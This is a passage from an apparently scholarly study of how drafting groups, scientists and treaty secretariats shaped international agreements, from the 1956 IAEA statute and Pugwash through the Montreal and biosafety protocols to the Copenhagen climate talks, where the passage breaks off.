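The enlarged group met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956, five weeks later than planned because India had asked for more time. The American delegation, under James Wadsworth, brought a thorough revision of the 1955 draft, which became the main basis for the talks. In his confidential report to the secretary of state, Wadsworth (1956) wrote that the twelve adopted most provisions unanimously. India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union opposed a few important ones, which passed by nine votes to three.

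Safeguards, the measures against diverting material to weapons, became much stricter. The 1955 draft allowed for some inspection but did not list it among the agency's functions. Over the winter, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission had worked out the minimum controls the United States would require before supplying material. A state that wanted the agency's help would have to submit its reactor designs for approval, keep records, account for its uranium, and let the agency decide what happened to the plutonium. Inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data". The new members did not cause this tightening, and India tried to reverse part of it.

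The controls would apply only to projects that the agency assisted, or that governments placed under them voluntarily. Signing the statute did not open a country to inspection, so the United States and the Soviet Union could support strict rules with little effect on their own programmes. Soviet delegates said openly that the burden would fall on poorer countries. They called the controls an infringement of sovereignty, but eventually voted for them.

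The United States had to give up more on the Board of Governors. It had wanted a small board made up mainly of contributing countries. India and the Soviet Union insisted on seats for each region, while the five uranium producers, now including Brazil, defended their places. The meeting adjourned for four weeks of private talks. India then produced a formula that combined technical standing with geography, and nine delegations accepted it after adding two seats, one meant for Western Europe and one for Latin America.

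The resulting board had 23 members, ten elected by the General Conference and thirteen chosen by the outgoing board. States no longer had to contribute anything to qualify for a seat. Wadsworth wrote that his delegation had accepted this "reluctantly", but he also counted at least thirteen likely members that would work with the United States.

The new members also made concessions in return. The Soviet delegation dropped its demand that the General Assembly and the Security Council control the agency, and it accepted wording that allowed for a pool of nuclear material. It kept six reservations, including calls for a limit on the agency's budget and a board seat for communist China, but said that its vote obliged it to defend the formula for the board at the coming conference.

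### The New York conference

The sponsors invited 87 governments to New York, and 82 attended the conference, which ran from 20 September to 26 October 1956. Only members of the UN or its specialised agencies could attend. This rule, much like the one that later kept East Germany out of Stockholm, excluded communist China. *Atomic Energy Control*, a June 1956 press report, mentions that the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India had objected to inviting Nationalist China, South Korea and Vietnam.

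The twelve had also approved the conference's rules of procedure, which required a two-thirds majority for any change to their draft. Gerard Smith, a State Department official responsible for atomic energy, thought this requirement had "paid off excellently". Smith (1956), *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, a confidential note written a week after the close, counted some sixty amendments that went to a vote. Half passed, all with American support.

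The wider membership did not change the formula for the board. The closest attempt was a proposal by Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria to give Africa and the Middle East more seats. It received 26 votes for and 26 against, with 18 abstentions, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. By then the Soviet Union was urging other delegations to keep the formula because it protected the places of Poland and Czechoslovakia. India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, said his government would accept the formula as the product of give and take. If the Soviet Union and India had been outside the drafting group, a few more delegations could easily have voted for the proposal.

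The critics got two concessions. The General Conference would consider a review of the whole statute, including the board, at its fifth annual session. And all six elected seats on the Preparatory Commission, the temporary body that would set up the agency, went to Asia, Africa and Latin America.

They had more success in expanding the General Conference's powers. Indonesia and Pakistan proposed letting it discuss anything within the statute's scope, and the amendment passed by 76 votes to none. Other amendments let the General Conference decide questions that the board referred to it and approve the board's choice of director general. A Polish proposal to let it set the agency's general policy failed by 37 votes to 24. The General Conference therefore gained more say over the board, but the board still ran the agency.

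About half the debate concerned safeguards, and most of that concerned India's objections. India wanted to exclude natural uranium from the accounts and to let countries keep the plutonium their reactors produced, under inspection. Its delegates argued that otherwise a board dominated by the advanced countries could decide indefinitely how much nuclear fuel other countries could have. The Americans feared that stocks of plutonium with no immediate civilian use would build up around the world.

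Under the compromise, a country could keep what it needed for research or for reactors already running or under construction, and had to deposit the rest with the agency. Natural uranium remained subject to accounting. Smith thought the board would have adopted the same policy anyway, and that the agency had lost only the power to refuse a particular peaceful use of plutonium. He had an interest in playing down the concession, but Bechhoefer and Stein also noted that, with the technology of the time, countries could keep very little plutonium under the exception.

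### How much the drafting group mattered

The Preparatory Commission consisted of the twelve drafting states and the six elected ones. It hired a staff, prepared the first General Conference and chose the thirteen designated members of the first board. The drafting states therefore held two thirds of the seats on the body that chose more than half of the board. Late in the conference, the Soviet delegation had suggested that an American head the commission's staff if a Russian became the deputy. Governments had settled the statute before the agency had its first staff.

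Moravcsik's argument that interested governments do their own organising fits this history well. The United States had the idea, the fissionable material and the diplomats. It also had a good alternative in bilateral agreements, under which it supplied nuclear technology directly and sent its own inspectors. Smith expected countries on good terms with Washington to prefer these agreements because they were quicker. The agency's controls would then cover only the few states that did not want to depend on one of the nuclear suppliers, and he warned that the general acceptance of the statute "may prove somewhat illusory".

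Developing countries had more influence than the votes in New York suggest. Elisabeth Röhrlich's *The Cold War, the developing world*, a history based on UN, IAEA, American, British and South African archives, finds that decolonisation and developing countries' growing weight at the UN shaped the agency, as did superpower relations. She writes that uranium producers and future recipients of aid often formed rival blocs, while the Americans and Soviets at times got on strikingly well. The recipients had much of their influence before the conference. Their complaints in the General Assembly helped bring about both the conference and the larger drafting group, and India then wrote the basis of the compromise on the board.

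Bechhoefer and Stein recommended that future treaties follow the same procedure, in which a small but representative group writes the draft and a full conference can change it only by a two-thirds vote. They had helped to run the procedure and were naturally pleased with the result. Conditions also favoured it in this case, since the states that would face inspection were mostly hoping to receive something, and the states with nuclear weapons would not have to open their weapons programmes.

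### The scientists who met at Pugwash

Scientists played a small official part in the IAEA negotiation. In August 1955 experts from six governments met in Geneva to discuss how to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Five weeks later the Soviet Union accepted in principle that the agency should have its own inspectors and custody of materials, and the State Department thought the Geneva meeting might have helped. The meeting was not why Moscow joined the negotiation, because Moscow had already offered to join in July.

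The Pugwash meetings were unofficial. The first was held in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met for four days in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Two years earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died. Russell organised the 1957 meeting with the physicists Joseph Rotblat and Cecil Powell and with Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist born in Pugwash, paid for it. A small committee, with Rotblat as secretary-general, arranged later meetings.

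Participants spoke for themselves, as they do in today's unofficial dialogues on AI safety, so an American could try out an idea that Washington had not approved, and a Russian could show interest without committing Moscow. The Russians were less independent than they appeared, since they needed official permission to travel and reported to the authorities when they returned. This made Western governments worry about propaganda, but it also meant that Soviet officials were likely to hear what the Americans said. Scientists who advised the American government carried ideas back to it. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, for example, attended the Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960, just before he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

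### The test ban and missile defence

The talks on banning nuclear tests provide the clearest example of a Pugwash idea reaching heads of government. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the Soviet Union when instruments could not distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet leaders regarded these visits as a cover for spying. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon called "black boxes", to reduce the number of visits needed. In December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three of these stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.

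The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and they never agreed on a number with the Soviets. The treaty the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests to continue, so it needed neither black boxes nor visiting inspectors. The idea of unmanned stations was not entirely new, because an American government panel had considered it in 1959. The scientists probably made the proposal easier for Moscow to take up, but the treaty did not depend on it. Governments had been negotiating since 1958, radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders.

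Pugwash is more likely to have influenced the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Early in 1964 two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued at a Pugwash meeting in India that such defences would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviet participants found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon. So did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to him in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which largely reflected that argument.

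Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, credits contacts between scientists with part of this change. The long delay is consistent with slow persuasion, but other causes could also have contributed in that time. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and had serious technical limits, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, which gave Soviet leaders a new reason to negotiate. But someone had to explain to Soviet leaders why limiting defences might be in their interest, and Soviet scientists had been hearing the case from American colleagues for years before McNamara made it to Kosygin.

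Evangelista also explains why such influence was uneven. In the centralised Soviet system, a scientist who had the leader's attention could affect policy quickly, without winning over a parliament or the public, but could do very little once the leader stopped listening.

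## The ozone, climate and biodiversity secretariats

In the ozone negotiations of the 1980s, an international secretariat did some of the work that the Pugwash scientists had done unofficially. UNEP, the environment programme that governments had created after the Stockholm conference, brought researchers together and presented their findings to diplomats. Its head then proposed how far and how fast governments should act.

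The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could break it down. UNEP adopted a plan of action in 1977, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, said in his March 1985 speech *Facing a Distant Threat* that a UNEP working group had later met seven times in three years to draft a treaty. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention that month, but it set no limits on CFCs.

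The Montreal Protocol set the limits in September 1987. It initially called for a 50 percent cut by 1999 (The Foreign Service Journal, *Climate Change Negotiations*, 2010). Benedick (2005), its former chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee that people generally consider it the most successful environmental treaty in history.

### Tolba and the Montreal Protocol

The United States and its allies reopened the question of limits at the last moment of the Vienna conference by introducing a resolution. It authorised UNEP to hold a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls and then resume negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed it, and many governments had little enthusiasm for it. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a college essay that draws on Benedick's book about the talks, attributes the resolution's passage partly to Denmark,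 West Germany and the Netherlands and partly to pressure from Tolba.

Tolba did not personally take part in the first two rounds, in December 1986 and February 1987, which Winfried Lang of Austria chaired. After the second, European and American delegates went home with different predictions of ozone loss, and Tolba feared that governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. In April UNEP brought the main modellers to Würzburg, in West Germany. Each ran the same nine scenarios, from moderate limits on CFCs to severe ones. The results were very similar, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), and most differences between models were smaller than the margin of error within each. A truly global freeze on emissions would keep ozone loss below 2 percent by 2050, but controls on the two main CFCs alone would not be enough. Governments could still argue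 about the cost of controls, but Tolba told them at the next round that they could no longer cite scientific disagreement.

At that round, in Geneva in late April, he proposed a freeze at 1986 levels in 1990, followed by a cut of 20 percentage points every two years, which would end production by 2000. The European Community would accept a freeze and one automatic cut of 20 percent, but wanted any further cuts to depend on reviews. The United States wanted scheduled cuts that would eventually eliminate most uses. Japan and the Soviet Union warned against asking for too much at the start.

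Tolba then discussed the article on controls with a small group of delegation heads from the United States, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, Denmark, Belgium and the European Commission. Negroponte (1987) describes the resulting draft in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, a confidential memo to the acting secretary of state. It provided for a freeze within two years of the protocol's entry into force, a 20 percent cut two years later and then a further 30 percent cut. The last cut would either need a majority vote after six years or take effect after eight years unless two thirds voted against it. No delegation formally agreed to the draft. Canada and the Nordic countries thought it might be too weak, and the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong, but most expected the final protocol to be similar.

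Tolba held more informal consultations in Brussels at the end of June. According to a footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), issued in July, he then inserted every figure in the article himself. The freeze would now begin one year after entry into force, and the 20 percent cut would follow after four years. Production and consumption would fall to half after eight or ten years, unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for at least half of world consumption, decided otherwise. The draft no longer included the option that required a vote in favour, so governments that disliked the last cut would need a large majority to stop it. The protocol came into force in 1989, and its 1999 deadline matches Tolba's ten-year figure.

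The small group had no member from a developing country. Egypt's delegate chaired separate talks on developing countries' situation, but the article on countries with low consumption was still unfinished in July, and the lawyers drafting the text asked the Montreal meeting to give it special priority. China and India later refused to join without technical help. Tolba's method quickly produced a compromise among the main producers but did less to build participation.

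### What the United States and industry did

Tolba had asked for production to end by 2000 and got half of that reduction. He was building on a draft that Lang had written after the February round. The European Commission's delegate said in Geneva that Lang's draft had greatly helped the Community to re-examine its position, and the Community had accepted the 20 percent cut by the time the Geneva round opened. We cannot tell from a footnote whether Tolba chose the later figures or wrote down what delegations had told him they could accept.

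In February 1987 John Whitehead, the US deputy secretary of state, urged Tolba to take an active role, and in May Negroponte drafted a message thanking him for doing so. In principal-agent terms, the agent took the initiative with the encouragement of its most powerful principal.

Officials in Washington disagreed about the text. Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a firm, almost automatic schedule of cuts, to give companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes. Negroponte expected the Interior Department and the White House budget office to resist. He warned that retreating significantly from the Geneva text would be politically damaging, because the American press had welcomed it. Tolba's draft may therefore have helped the American officials who wanted firm cuts. They also had other support, including from senators Al Gore and Tim Wirth, whom The Foreign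 Service Journal lists among the leading advocates of action in Congress.

The chemical industry was more reluctant. DuPont, a major CFC producer, told Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive and that there was no imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Companies had little reason to invest in replacements while they could keep selling CFCs, and a fixed timetable would change that. Sweden's delegate argued in Geneva that the treaty should give producers a clear signal to look for alternatives. Japan worried that a few countries would monopolise the new technology. UNEP could help governments agree on a date, but companies had to develop the replacements, some of which later turned out to damage ozone too, though less severely.

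If Tolba had been passive, the United States would still have pressed for cuts and Lang would still have chaired the talks, so a freeze and a 20 percent cut seem likely even then. Tolba more plausibly contributed to the second cut and to the speed, since governments adopted the protocol less than five months after the Geneva round. His admirers credit him with much more. IGSD's obituary, *Dr. Mostafa Tolba, Father of Montreal Protocol, Dies at 93* (2016), praises him for knowing when to lock negotiators in a room until they found a solution, and he gave his own account in *Global environmental diplomacy*. The 1987 drafts and Negroponte's memo are better evidence because they were written before anyone knew the treaty would succeed.

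Governments continued to draw on science after they had negotiated the protocol. It required regular reviews of its controls, and the parties set up panels on science, the environment, technology and economics to inform those reviews. Governments based the changes they adopted in London in 1990 on a synthesis of the panels' findings.

### The climate secretariat's straitjacket

One famous treaty cannot show how often secretariats have such influence. *Managers of Global Change* (2009), by a team under Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, compares nine international bureaucracies working on the environment, from the World Bank to the small secretariats of the ozone, climate, biodiversity and desertification treaties. It defines influence as the sum of the observable effects attributable to a bureaucracy, which is much broader than the definition Ege and colleagues use.

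They distinguished cognitive, normative and executive influence. A secretariat has cognitive influence when it changes what governments and others know or believe, as UNEP did with the Würzburg comparison. It has normative influence when it shapes a negotiation's procedures, its list of participants or the way people define the issues, as Tolba's small group did. It has executive influence when it helps governments carry out what they have agreed, for instance by training officials. To explain differences among the nine, the team looked at the kind of problem each body dealt with, its formal mandate and rules, and its people and procedures.

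In his chapter "Making a Living in a Straitjacket", Per-Olof Busch concluded that the staff of the UN climate convention, a "technocratic bureaucracy", had had no autonomous political influence, largely because of the nature of the problem. CFCs came from a limited number of producers, whereas limits on greenhouse gases affect energy, transport and farming in every country, so governments have more reason to watch the staff closely. Busch, Siebenhüner and a third colleague also found that the staff had internalized the limits on their role and had rarely tried to broker agreements openly.

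The secretariat began in 1991, when a UN official put together a team of about a dozen. By 2017 it had about 500 employees and an annual budget of roughly $90 million. But scholars revised the straitjacket thesis mainly because of a change in whom the staff worked with. *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies* (2024), by Thomas Hickmann and three colleagues, is a chapter in Jörgens, Kolleck and Well's edited volume, *International Public Administrations in Environmental Governance*. It examines three initiatives involving cities, companies and civil society, using documents and 17 interviews with secretariat staff and representatives of outside organisations.

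Momentum for Change, which began in 2011, publicised successful climate projects and later gave them awards. The climate secretariat's mandate did not cover such a campaign, so the team led by the secretariat's head, Christiana Figueres, sought money from the Gates Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation, the World Economic Forum and others. Governments could not officially object to a campaign funded outside the regular budget, and they ended up welcoming it, which surprised some staff.

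The secretariat worked with partners on the other two initiatives. It launched the Lima–Paris Action Agenda in December 2014 with Peru, France and the UN Secretary-General's office, to encourage climate action across society before the 2015 Paris conference. It also helped Peru set up NAZCA, an online register of climate commitments. By 2017 it held 12,549 commitments, including 2,508 from cities and 2,138 from companies. The idea was that governments would accept a more ambitious agreement if they saw that their own cities, voters and firms favoured one.

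Political scientists call this approach orchestration. An international body works through an intermediary, such as a network of cities, to influence a target, in this case national governments. Hickmann and colleagues conclude that the secretariat was loosening the tight constraints on its role, but they do not claim that it had substantially altered climate politics.

Their evidence about the intermediaries is also less conclusive than the size of the register suggests. NAZCA took data from existing registers such as the Carbon Disclosure Project, so many of its entries may be promises that cities and companies had already made elsewhere. It is also unclear how much of the outreach was the staff's own idea. Governments helped launch two of the initiatives, and in 2011 they had asked the secretariat to hold expert meetings with companies and compile examples of climate action. Momentum for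 Change is the best evidence that staff went beyond their instructions, though only four people were working on it in late 2016.

### Weak bodies with ambitious staff

Even a secretariat with such a narrow mandate may attempt a public campaign. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (2024), by Michael Bauer and three colleagues, compared the staffs of nine international organisations, including the ILO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and found that formal freedom and ambition do not necessarily go together.

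Each body's autonomy score is the sum of eight indicators and ranges from 0 to 8. Four indicators measure whether staff can form their own views: how concentrated they are in a few nationalities, how many have permanent contracts, whether leaders come from inside the organisation and how important its research units are. The other four measure whether staff can act on those views: influence over the agenda, power to sanction members, staff numbers and independent income.

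A second score measured administrative style, the staff's usual way of working, across nine activities such as raising new issues, mobilising outside support and promoting policies after their adoption. It drew on 124 interviews at the organisations' headquarters between 2015 and 2017. Staff with an entrepreneurial style seek out problems and supporters, while those with a servant style wait for requests.

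The IMF had both high autonomy and an entrepreneurial style. UNHCR had little formal autonomy and depended on about twenty donor countries, yet its staff described themselves as willing to confront governments, usually in private first. Bauer and colleagues call this the paradox of weakness. The ILO, UNESCO and the OECD had considerable autonomy but a servant style. An ILO official said, "We are the pen holders, we do as told." Yet ILO staff wrote the draft conclusions on supply chains, so an official can draft a text without thinking of it as influence.

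One explanation is that a weak body has to keep proving its worth, while a secure one can wait for governments to come to it. No organisation in the sample clearly combined low autonomy with a servant style, perhaps because governments have little use for such a body. The boundaries between the groups are not exact, though. The secretariat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) was an early example of the paradox of weakness, yet in this comparison it comes closest to that combination.

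The climate secretariat under Figueres resembles UNHCR, one of the nine bodies Bauer and colleagues studied, although none of the nine was a treaty secretariat. The scores for style rest on how officials described their own work. Bauer and colleagues say they measured the potential for influence and did not test whether any of the bodies had changed a policy.

### Working from inside and outside

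*Environmental Treaty Secretariats as Attention-Seeking Bureaucracies* (2024), by Mareike Well and three colleagues, argues that secretariats have to compete for the attention of climate and biodiversity negotiators, who have more information than they have time to read. Principal-agent theory often assumes that a secretariat gains power from information that governments don't have, but most of these negotiators are experienced officials with ministries behind them. A secretariat can seek their attention from inside the negotiation, mainly through the chair, or from outside, by persuading other organisations and the public to put pressure on governments.

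The inside route works because the chair and the secretariat need each other. A chair has political authority but may lack time and technical knowledge. The staff know the subject and how far each delegation is likely to compromise, but governments expect them to be neutral. Delegations more readily accept a compromise suggested by the staff when the chair presents it, and the staff take no credit.

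The study draws on 21 interviews, seven with climate staff and fourteen with biodiversity staff, along with documents and observation of the negotiations between 2014 and 2022. One climate official said that in one part of the Paris talks, no government could table an acceptable text and delegates did not trust even the chairs to write one, so the secretariat wrote it. "The decision was entirely drafted by us," the official said of a section that later went into the Paris Agreement.

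This may well be true, but it is one anonymous official's account of the office's own success. The official also said delegates turned to the secretariat because they trusted nobody else to balance their positions. A text written to balance those positions may contain very little that the staff wanted, so writing it might not count as influence by Ege and colleagues' test.

Figueres sought support from outside the negotiations more openly than earlier heads of the secretariat had. Before Paris, her office encouraged mayors, investors, companies and religious leaders to speak publicly about the benefits of climate action. She thanked governments and cities on social media for their promises, and she met the Pope to discuss how his encyclical on the environment might address climate change. Well and colleagues think the campaign arguably helped change how governments saw the economics of climate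 policy. Other scholars explain Paris through pressure from civil society, diplomacy among the great powers, French leadership or the design of the agreement. A study based mainly on secretariat interviews cannot separate these causes.

The staff of the UN biodiversity convention have somewhat more freedom to act. Their mandate requires them to coordinate with other international bodies, and they can hold workshops for individual countries, which the climate secretariat cannot do. When a few governments showed interest in ocean acidification and marine mining, the staff looked for ways to make this a larger issue, hoping that the convention's conference would endorse the subject and ask them to do more.

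The biodiversity secretariat worked in a similar way with business. It held its first events for companies from 2005, and in 2010 governments asked it to set up a forum where they could meet businesses. The EU later funded the programme. A record of staff activity followed by a formal decision is better evidence of agenda-setting than an official's recollection. However, the staff built on an interest some governments already had, and asking for a forum is a small concession compared with accepting a limit on fishing or farming.

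### Surveys and network maps

Interviews with staff are bound to reflect how the staff see themselves, so researchers have also asked other people. In 2015 and 2016, Well and colleagues' research group surveyed participants in the climate and biodiversity conferences. Respondents trusted the two secretariats for both procedural information and policy expertise. Trust matters for the inside route because a delegate who distrusts the staff will probably reject their suggestions.

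Network studies offer another check. One common measure, degree centrality, is the number of an organisation's contacts divided by the number it could have. An organisation that exchanges information with 60 of 100 others scores 0.6. Other measures give more weight to organisations that connect groups with no direct contact with each other. The volume by Jörgens and colleagues ranks the most central organisations in the combined climate and biodiversity networks. Well and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the climate secretariat holds a central position in the flow of information around the negotiations.

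Researchers could also observe these contacts on Twitter. *Identifying the Hidden Influence of International Treaty Secretariats on Environmental Policy-Making* (Saerbeck, Jörgens and colleagues) proposed mapping Figueres's place in the online discussion of the 2013 climate conference. It argued that with recorded interactions, researchers would not have to rely on biased statements. Such data can show who attracted public attention, but not what happened in a closed drafting group.

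Researchers sometimes assume too quickly that a well-positioned secretariat has influence. Archi Rastogi, an evaluator at the Green Climate Fund, describes an example in Policy Options (2021). A study of the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which the United States and Canada run jointly, found that officials trusted its secretariat and that it held a strong position in their networks. The study concluded from this that the secretariat had a high ability to influence fisheries decisions. It may have had that ability, but the finding doesn't establish whether the secretariat used it or whether any decision came out differently.

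A treaty secretariat is almost certain to be central because governments pay it to send documents to everyone and answer their questions, so centrality alone does not show that it influences negotiations. Trust is just as hard to interpret. Delegates may trust a secretariat because its advice has changed their minds, or because it has never proposed anything they disliked. Survey respondents also had no passive secretariat to compare theirs with.

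The climate secretariat was presumably at the centre of its network both in 2009, when the Copenhagen climate summit failed to produce a new treaty, and in 2015, when the Paris conference succeeded, so its position alone can't explain the difference. Figueres's campaign between the two conferences might be part of the explanation, but American and Chinese policy also changed during that period. Researchers could compare governments that the campaign reached early with those it reached late or not at all, and check whether their negotiating positions moved at different times.

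## How failed talks on biosafety and climate were rescued

Two other pairs of conferences are easier to compare than Copenhagen and Paris, because the meetings in each pair were only about a year apart. Governments failed to agree on trade in genetically modified organisms in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, then adopted a protocol in Montreal eleven months later. They failed to adopt a climate agreement in Copenhagen in December 2009, then adopted one in Cancún, Mexico, a year later. In each pair, mostly the same governments attended both meetings, with broadly the same interests, but the organisers ran the second meeting differently.

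### Five groups at Cartagena

Under the 1992 biodiversity convention, governments agreed to consider a protocol on living modified organisms, the diplomats' term for plants, animals and microbes altered with modern biotechnology. A working group under Veit Koester of Denmark began drafting in 1996. The draft's central idea was "advance informed agreement", which meant that an exporter would notify the importing country and wait for its decision before first shipping such an organism. Governments disagreed most about whether this should apply to grain for food, animal feed or processing. It was often hard to know how much modified grain a shipment contained or where it would end up.

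Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, all grain exporters, formed the Miami Group, which first met in Miami in the summer of 1998. They wanted a narrow protocol that would leave trade rules intact. The Like-Minded Group, which contained most developing countries, wanted strict rules for all modified organisms and the products made from them. The European Union wanted importers to be able to refuse a product before the science was certain, and it would not put the protocol below trade agreements. The Central and Eastern European countries often agreed with the EU. Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland called themselves the Compromise Group.

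The biosafety talks were already in trouble before delegates reached Colombia. After the previous session, in August 1998, thirteen of the draft's forty articles were still entirely in brackets. According to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), a law journal article, governments had not resolved any of the basic issues by then. Biodiversity officials had dominated the early sessions, and many governments had not finished coordinating their positions with their trade, farming and science ministries.

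On 18 February, a day before the official deadline, Koester replaced the bracketed draft with his own compromise text. It focused delegates on the main disputes, but few of them liked it. According to *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, some accused him of trying to impose an unbalanced compromise, while others thought he should have been more forceful. Many asked why he had waited so long. Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, then called a few countries together as the "Friends of the Minister", which angered the rest. Five versions of the text circulated in all. When the working group forwarded the last one to the conference meant to adopt it, more than fifty countries recorded reservations.

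Mayr presided over that conference and changed his approach on its first day. He created a "Group of 10" with four spokespeople for the Like-Minded Group, two for the Miami Group, and one each for the EU, the Central and Eastern Europeans, the Compromise Group, and Central America and the Caribbean. Each spokesperson could bring two advisers, and other delegates could watch. So many watched in the last hours that there was only standing room.

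The EU offered the Miami Group a package based on Koester's text. Under this package, the protocol's members would decide at their first meeting how the consent procedure should apply to grain, and a sentence in the preamble would replace the article on other international agreements. The EU would also give up a paragraph that let importers refuse an organism without full scientific certainty. The other groups supported the package, with an amendment, but the Miami Group refused it and proposed suspending the conference.

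The talks failed after Mayr had opened them up, but some experienced negotiators were "elated" by the openness of the last two days. One told the Bulletin that at least "we all saw for ourselves how hard everyone tried".

### Mayr's round table

Mayr met the groups' spokespeople in Montreal on 1 July 1999. In his *Informal Consultations on Biosafety Protocol* (1999), a summary published by the convention's secretariat, he wrote that they had all clearly committed to having a protocol. In September he held five days of consultations in Vienna. The groups met separately for the first two days, met with each other on the third, and spent the last two at a round table.

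Each of the five groups had two spokespeople at the table, so the six grain exporters had as many seats as the Like-Minded Group, which had held twice as many in the Group of 10. Each group had to settle its internal disagreements before speaking, so Mayr had five positions to reconcile instead of more than a hundred. He drew coloured balls to set the speaking order and asked questions when a position was unclear. At the next meeting, in Montreal, he used coloured teddy bears instead. The Third World Network, a campaign group that wanted strict rules, recalled that delegates spoke more frankly in this setting.

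The Vienna talks produced no breakthrough, but the groups agreed on some basic concepts for grain and for the protocol's relationship to trade agreements. Mayr put these into a "non-paper", a draft without official status, which proposed a separate procedure for grain.

The final round in Montreal began on 20 January 2000 with four days of informal talks. Smaller groups under Swiss, Canadian and Cameroonian chairs worked on grain, the protocol's scope, and trade, and reported back to the round table, usually at least once a day. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) describes Mayr asking everyone in the room to stand, hold hands and think about how to move forward. He invited the ministers to a dinner and then included them in informal consultations, without a formal session for their speeches.

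Mayr also put pressure on the groups by telling them on the final Friday that he would present a text himself if they could not agree by the afternoon. Although the round table had let everyone follow the argument, he settled the last disputes in private talks with the groups that evening and through much of the night. The conference adopted the protocol at 4:50 on Saturday morning.

### What the exporters gained and lost

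The protocol's terms had changed too. The final text exempted grain from advance informed agreement, so the Miami Group no longer had to worry about what a future meeting would decide on it. Importing countries would make decisions on grain under their own laws, using information governments posted in an online clearing-house. Shipping documents had to state only that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms, although the members would decide on more detailed requirements within two years. The groups settled the documentation rule last, probably because it would cost exporters money immediately.

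In his *Press Statement Upon Adoption of the Biosafety Protocol* (2000), Frank Loy, who led the American delegation, called the result "a major improvement" on the Cartagena draft. He had a strong incentive to present it that way, but the change on grain supports his assessment.

The exporters in the Miami Group also made a concession, accepting a worse deal on precaution in January than the one they had rejected the previous February. They had argued that references to precaution in the preamble, the objective and an annex were enough. In Cartagena the EU had offered to drop the paragraph on refusing imports without scientific certainty. The Montreal text contains such a provision for organisms that will be released into the environment and another for grain.

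On trade rules, the groups agreed on wording that each side could read in its own way. The preamble states that the protocol does not change a country's rights and obligations under existing agreements, then adds that this is not meant to subordinate the protocol to those agreements. The US State Department said publicly that the protocol "in no way changes" rights and obligations under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while Falkner (2000), in *Regulating biotech trade*, concluded that it strengthens importers' right to reject shipments.

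Concessions to the exporters can therefore explain only part of the agreement. The exporters also gave way on precaution, plausibly because of events outside the talks. In late 1999 the United States, Canada and Japan proposed a WTO working party on biotechnology, which might have dealt with the subject on terms they preferred. The proposal failed because the WTO's ministerial conference in Seattle collapsed weeks before the Montreal meeting. *Battle royale of the 21st century* describes this failure and was published by GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers and welcomed the outcome. Meanwhile, European governments had stopped approving new genetically modified crops. The Third World Network thought public pressure had made them firmer by September, and even the mainstream press was blaming the Miami Group for the deadlock.

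In Moravcsik's terms, the exporters' fallback had worsened. According to Multinational Monitor (1999), nearly every delegation at Cartagena was proclaiming that "no protocol is better than a bad protocol". In Montreal, delegates kept repeating that the perfect is the enemy of the good. Governments had also had another year to work out their positions, and many had badly needed the time.

With a passive president, the outside pressure would have been the same, but there might have been no Vienna meeting and no draft on grain. The separate procedure for grain first appeared in Mayr's non-paper and, after considerable redrafting, became Article 11 of the treaty. That looks like successful brokering, though the idea may have come from the groups, since the non-paper was supposed to record what they had discussed in Vienna.

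### Copenhagen and the Danish text

The Copenhagen climate conference was supposed to produce the first comprehensive global climate agreement. *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) describes how the Danish hosts lost control of the talks.

Danish officials had privately prepared a compromise draft, and someone leaked it in the first week. Delegates saw writing the text as their job, and the "Danish text" suggested that the real negotiation was happening without them. The hosts were also fighting among themselves. The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, had an experienced team, but her chief adviser resigned a few weeks before the conference after a struggle with the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as president when the other leaders arrived. On the last night he called for a vote on the compromise, then admitted to the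 delegates that he did not know "your rules". Relations with the head of the UN climate secretariat were also tense, so the two could not rescue the conference together.

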